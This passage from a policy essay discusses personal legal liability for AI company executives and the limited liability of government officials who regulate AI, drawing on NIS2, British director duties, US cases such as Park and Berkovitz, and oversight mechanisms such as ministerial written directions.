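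EU law has begun to put similar pressure on the leaders of companies outside finance. Article 20 of NIS2 requires the management body of a covered organisation, usually its board, to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. A board that delegates everything to the CISO therefore breaks the rules. Member states must ensure that members of the management body can be held liable if the organisation fails to take the required measures. If other enforcement fails against one of the most important organisations, authorities can seek to suspend its chief executive from managing until it complies. However, Article 20 gives these duties to the whole management body rather than to named individuals, so it leaves the problem of shared responsibility that the British regime was designed to solve.

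British directors outside finance have a general duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) explains that AI creates no new duties for them but changes what they must do to fulfil existing ones. Unlike a Delaware company, a British company can't use its articles to excuse directors from liability for negligence. This stricter standard has led to few lawsuits, partly because shareholders need a judge's permission to continue one on the company's behalf.

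### Personal liability for AI executives

Giorgos Tsetis argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that AI executives can make billions from decisions that endanger other people while risking nothing themselves. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair growth supplement company, writes that his legal responsibility for the safety of its products kept him awake at night, which he considers a good thing. He had a checklist of what to test, but personal liability made him worry about what it left out. He has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so he would profit from the success of executives whose apparent interests he is arguing against.

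Under American food and drug law, executives can even be convicted without proof that they intended a violation. Inspectors twice found rodents in warehouses of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, and prosecutors charged both the company and its president, John Park. Park said that he had delegated the problem to reliable people, but he was convicted and fined only $250. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and hadn't done so.

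Tsetis wants a narrower rule for AI. He would punish executives who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the punishment should be civil or criminal. Prosecutors can already prosecute some of this conduct, as Sullivan's conviction shows. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum creating the Justice Department's new task force lists individuals engaged in unlawful conduct among the task force's targets. But prosecutors can only charge people with existing offences, and releasing a dangerous model with full disclosure isn't one.

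Personal liability may fall on the wrong person. Prosecutors charged Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, but not its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Regulators fined TSB's technology chief over the bank's IT migration, but not the chief executive who had led the bank through it. A company that expects a prosecution can shift the blame in advance by giving a vice-president a senior title but no power. Legislators could reduce this danger by making the chief executive liable for any major decision that she hasn't formally assigned, and by excusing anyone who objected in writing and was overruled.

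The threat of punishment can also encourage people to hide problems. An executive who faces prison for ignoring a warning may prefer that nobody puts warnings in writing, and her lawyers may insist on attending every safety meeting. Sullivan's conviction discourages executives from concealing a breach they know about, by making concealment more dangerous for them than the breach itself, but it does not deter an executive who arranges never to hear of one. To discourage this, the law would have to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and give credit for prompt reporting.

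Personal liability might lead good candidates to refuse the job. A security chief who could earn nearly as much as a consultant has little reason to risk a two-year lawsuit like Brown's. The people who remain may be those who worry least, which would defeat the purpose of liability. This objection is stronger for security chiefs than for chief executives, who get much larger rewards for the risk. It also depends on how clearly the law defines the offence. Brown's case alarmed security chiefs largely because they couldn't tell what he should have done differently.

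Insurance reduces the penalty that executives personally bear. *Outside Director Liability* (Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or settlements with their own money. Companies buy the policies, so the threat of liability mostly raises their insurance premiums. To counter this, British financial regulators forbid firms to insure against regulatory fines or to pay them on an employee's behalf.

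Even an uninsured fine may be too small to deter an executive. A $1 million fine would equal only 0.2% of a $500 million shareholding. A ban from running an AI developer would hurt her far more, and she could not pass it on to an insurer. Companies could also hold back part of an executive's shares for five years and cancel them if she turned out to have concealed a serious danger.

Legislators should start with a narrow form of personal liability. They could make executives liable for lying to regulators about safety, and for approving a release after a written warning of catastrophic harm without recording why they disagreed. Executives would not be liable for honest mistakes. Some reckless executives would escape liability by writing down bad reasons, but courts would have a record of those reasons, and many people become more careful when they have to sign their names.

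### Why officials are mostly immune

The officials who regulate AI face much less personal legal risk than the executives they regulate. Suppose the Commerce Department suspends a model for 18 days over a danger that turns out not to exist, and the developer loses $180 million in revenue. If the official who signed the order had to repay that money, few officials would sign such orders. If officials were also liable for failing to suspend a model that was dangerous, few people would take the job.

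Congress lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, except for decisions that involve judgment about policy. If an employee acted within the scope of her job, the government usually replaces her as the defendant. People can sometimes sue officials personally for violating a constitutional right, but officials are immune unless that right was already clearly established. In recent decades the Supreme Court has made such suits against federal officials very difficult.

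The exception doesn't protect the government when an official skips a step that the law requires. In 1979, a baby named Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving the required test data, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let them sue because officials had no discretion to ignore that requirement. No federal law yet requires officials to test a frontier model before release, so a similar lawsuit over AI would have little basis. If Congress makes such tests compulsory, the government could be sued when officials fail to do them.

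The argument for immunity is weaker for an official who owns shares in a developer. Immunity from damages doesn't cover crimes such as taking bribes, and federal officials commit an offence if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. Article 20 of NIS2 doesn't change national rules on the liability of public servants, so the head of a private hospital may face a penalty for poor security that the head of a public one does not.

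Officials can be held accountable for their decisions in other ways, but each has gaps. A judge can block an unlawful decision even when nobody can claim damages for it, as one did in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. However, Congress exempted export controls from the main statute companies use to challenge federal agencies. In June, Anthropic could have argued that the order suspending Claude Fable 5 was unconstitutional or exceeded the powers of the department that issued it, but not that it was merely unreasonable.

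Legislators can question officials, cut their budgets and demand documents. Democrats will run the committees of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and will probably ask members of the Super Intelligence Force to testify. But an administration can resist a subpoena for years, and a hearing on a suspended model may come long after the model is obsolete.

Government auditors are even slower but see more of the files. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can examine how an agency used its powers. Most large departments also have an inspector general who investigates them from within. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so their independence depends a good deal on the president they are supposed to check.

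Britain has a procedure for public spending that would also suit AI. The most senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for how it spends public money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the civil servant considers improper or poor value, the civil servant must ask for a written order. The minister can give one and take responsibility for it, but the order goes to the national auditor and a committee of Parliament, and the department normally publishes it. Congress could require the same of a Commerce Secretary who overruled the government's own testers, whether by stopping a model they thought safe or by leaving on sale a model they thought dangerous.
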